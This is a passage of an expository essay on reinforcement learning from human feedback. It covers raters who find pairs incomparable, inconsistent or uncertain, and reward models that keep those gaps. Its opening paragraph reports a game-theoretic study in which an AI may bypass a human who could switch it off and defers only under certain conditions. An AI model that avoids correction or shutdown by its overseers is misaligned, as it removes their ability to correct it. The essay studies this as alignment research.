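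An AI that mistakes gaps in a person's ranking for errors may see less reason to accept her supervision than it should. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which an AI can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. If the human is fully rational, the AI always does best to defer. If she makes mistakes, the AI will remain under her supervision only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what she wants. These results rest on the strong assumption that the AI's only goal is to satisfy the human's preferences.

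An obvious remedy is to let raters say that they cannot choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) offer raters four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Developers commonly discard pairs rated incomparable, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that the rater's objectives conflict, as speed and safety may in a self-driving car.

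Their model scores each answer the rater could give and turns the scores into probabilities, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. The score for preferring an option is half the sum of its leads on the objectives, and the score for "incomparable" rises as the leads move further apart. Suppose there are two objectives and the model's settings are α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first option leads by 4 on both objectives, the rater will prefer it about 94% of the time. If it leads by 4 on one and trails by 4 on the other, the rater will call the pair incomparable about 98% of the time. If the options are level on both, the rater will most likely call them equivalent.

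This keeps the gaps, but it has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in such extreme cases can have a convex loss function. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so without convexity the fitting process may settle on a solution that is not the best. Designers also have to decide in advance how many objectives there are, which is another choice of criteria. The result is a range of AI policies that trade off the objectives differently, and someone still has to choose between them.

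A rater who cannot choose may have no view at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions about which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. They measured how consistent raters were in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and changed average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is an example of the variation check, since nearly a fifth of the verdicts depended on which raters were trusted. The remaining raters are not necessarily right, since some of those removed may have been inconsistent because they were torn.

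We can also ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. Ten people are too few to establish the exact figures, but it seems sensible to give more weight to verdicts that people repeat.

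Even if developers discard the weak and unranked pairs, a reward model will still rank them, because it gives every response a score by extrapolating from the clear pairs. To preserve a gap in the ranking, developers have to record it and use a model that can represent it. They could fit a range of scores to each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did with data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. With a single score per response, their reward model preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When they fitted a range and judged each response by the bottom 1% of it, the figure fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But judging responses by the bottom of the range ranks every pair again. An AI could instead use the range to recognize when people's standards conflict,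 and ask the user which response they want.
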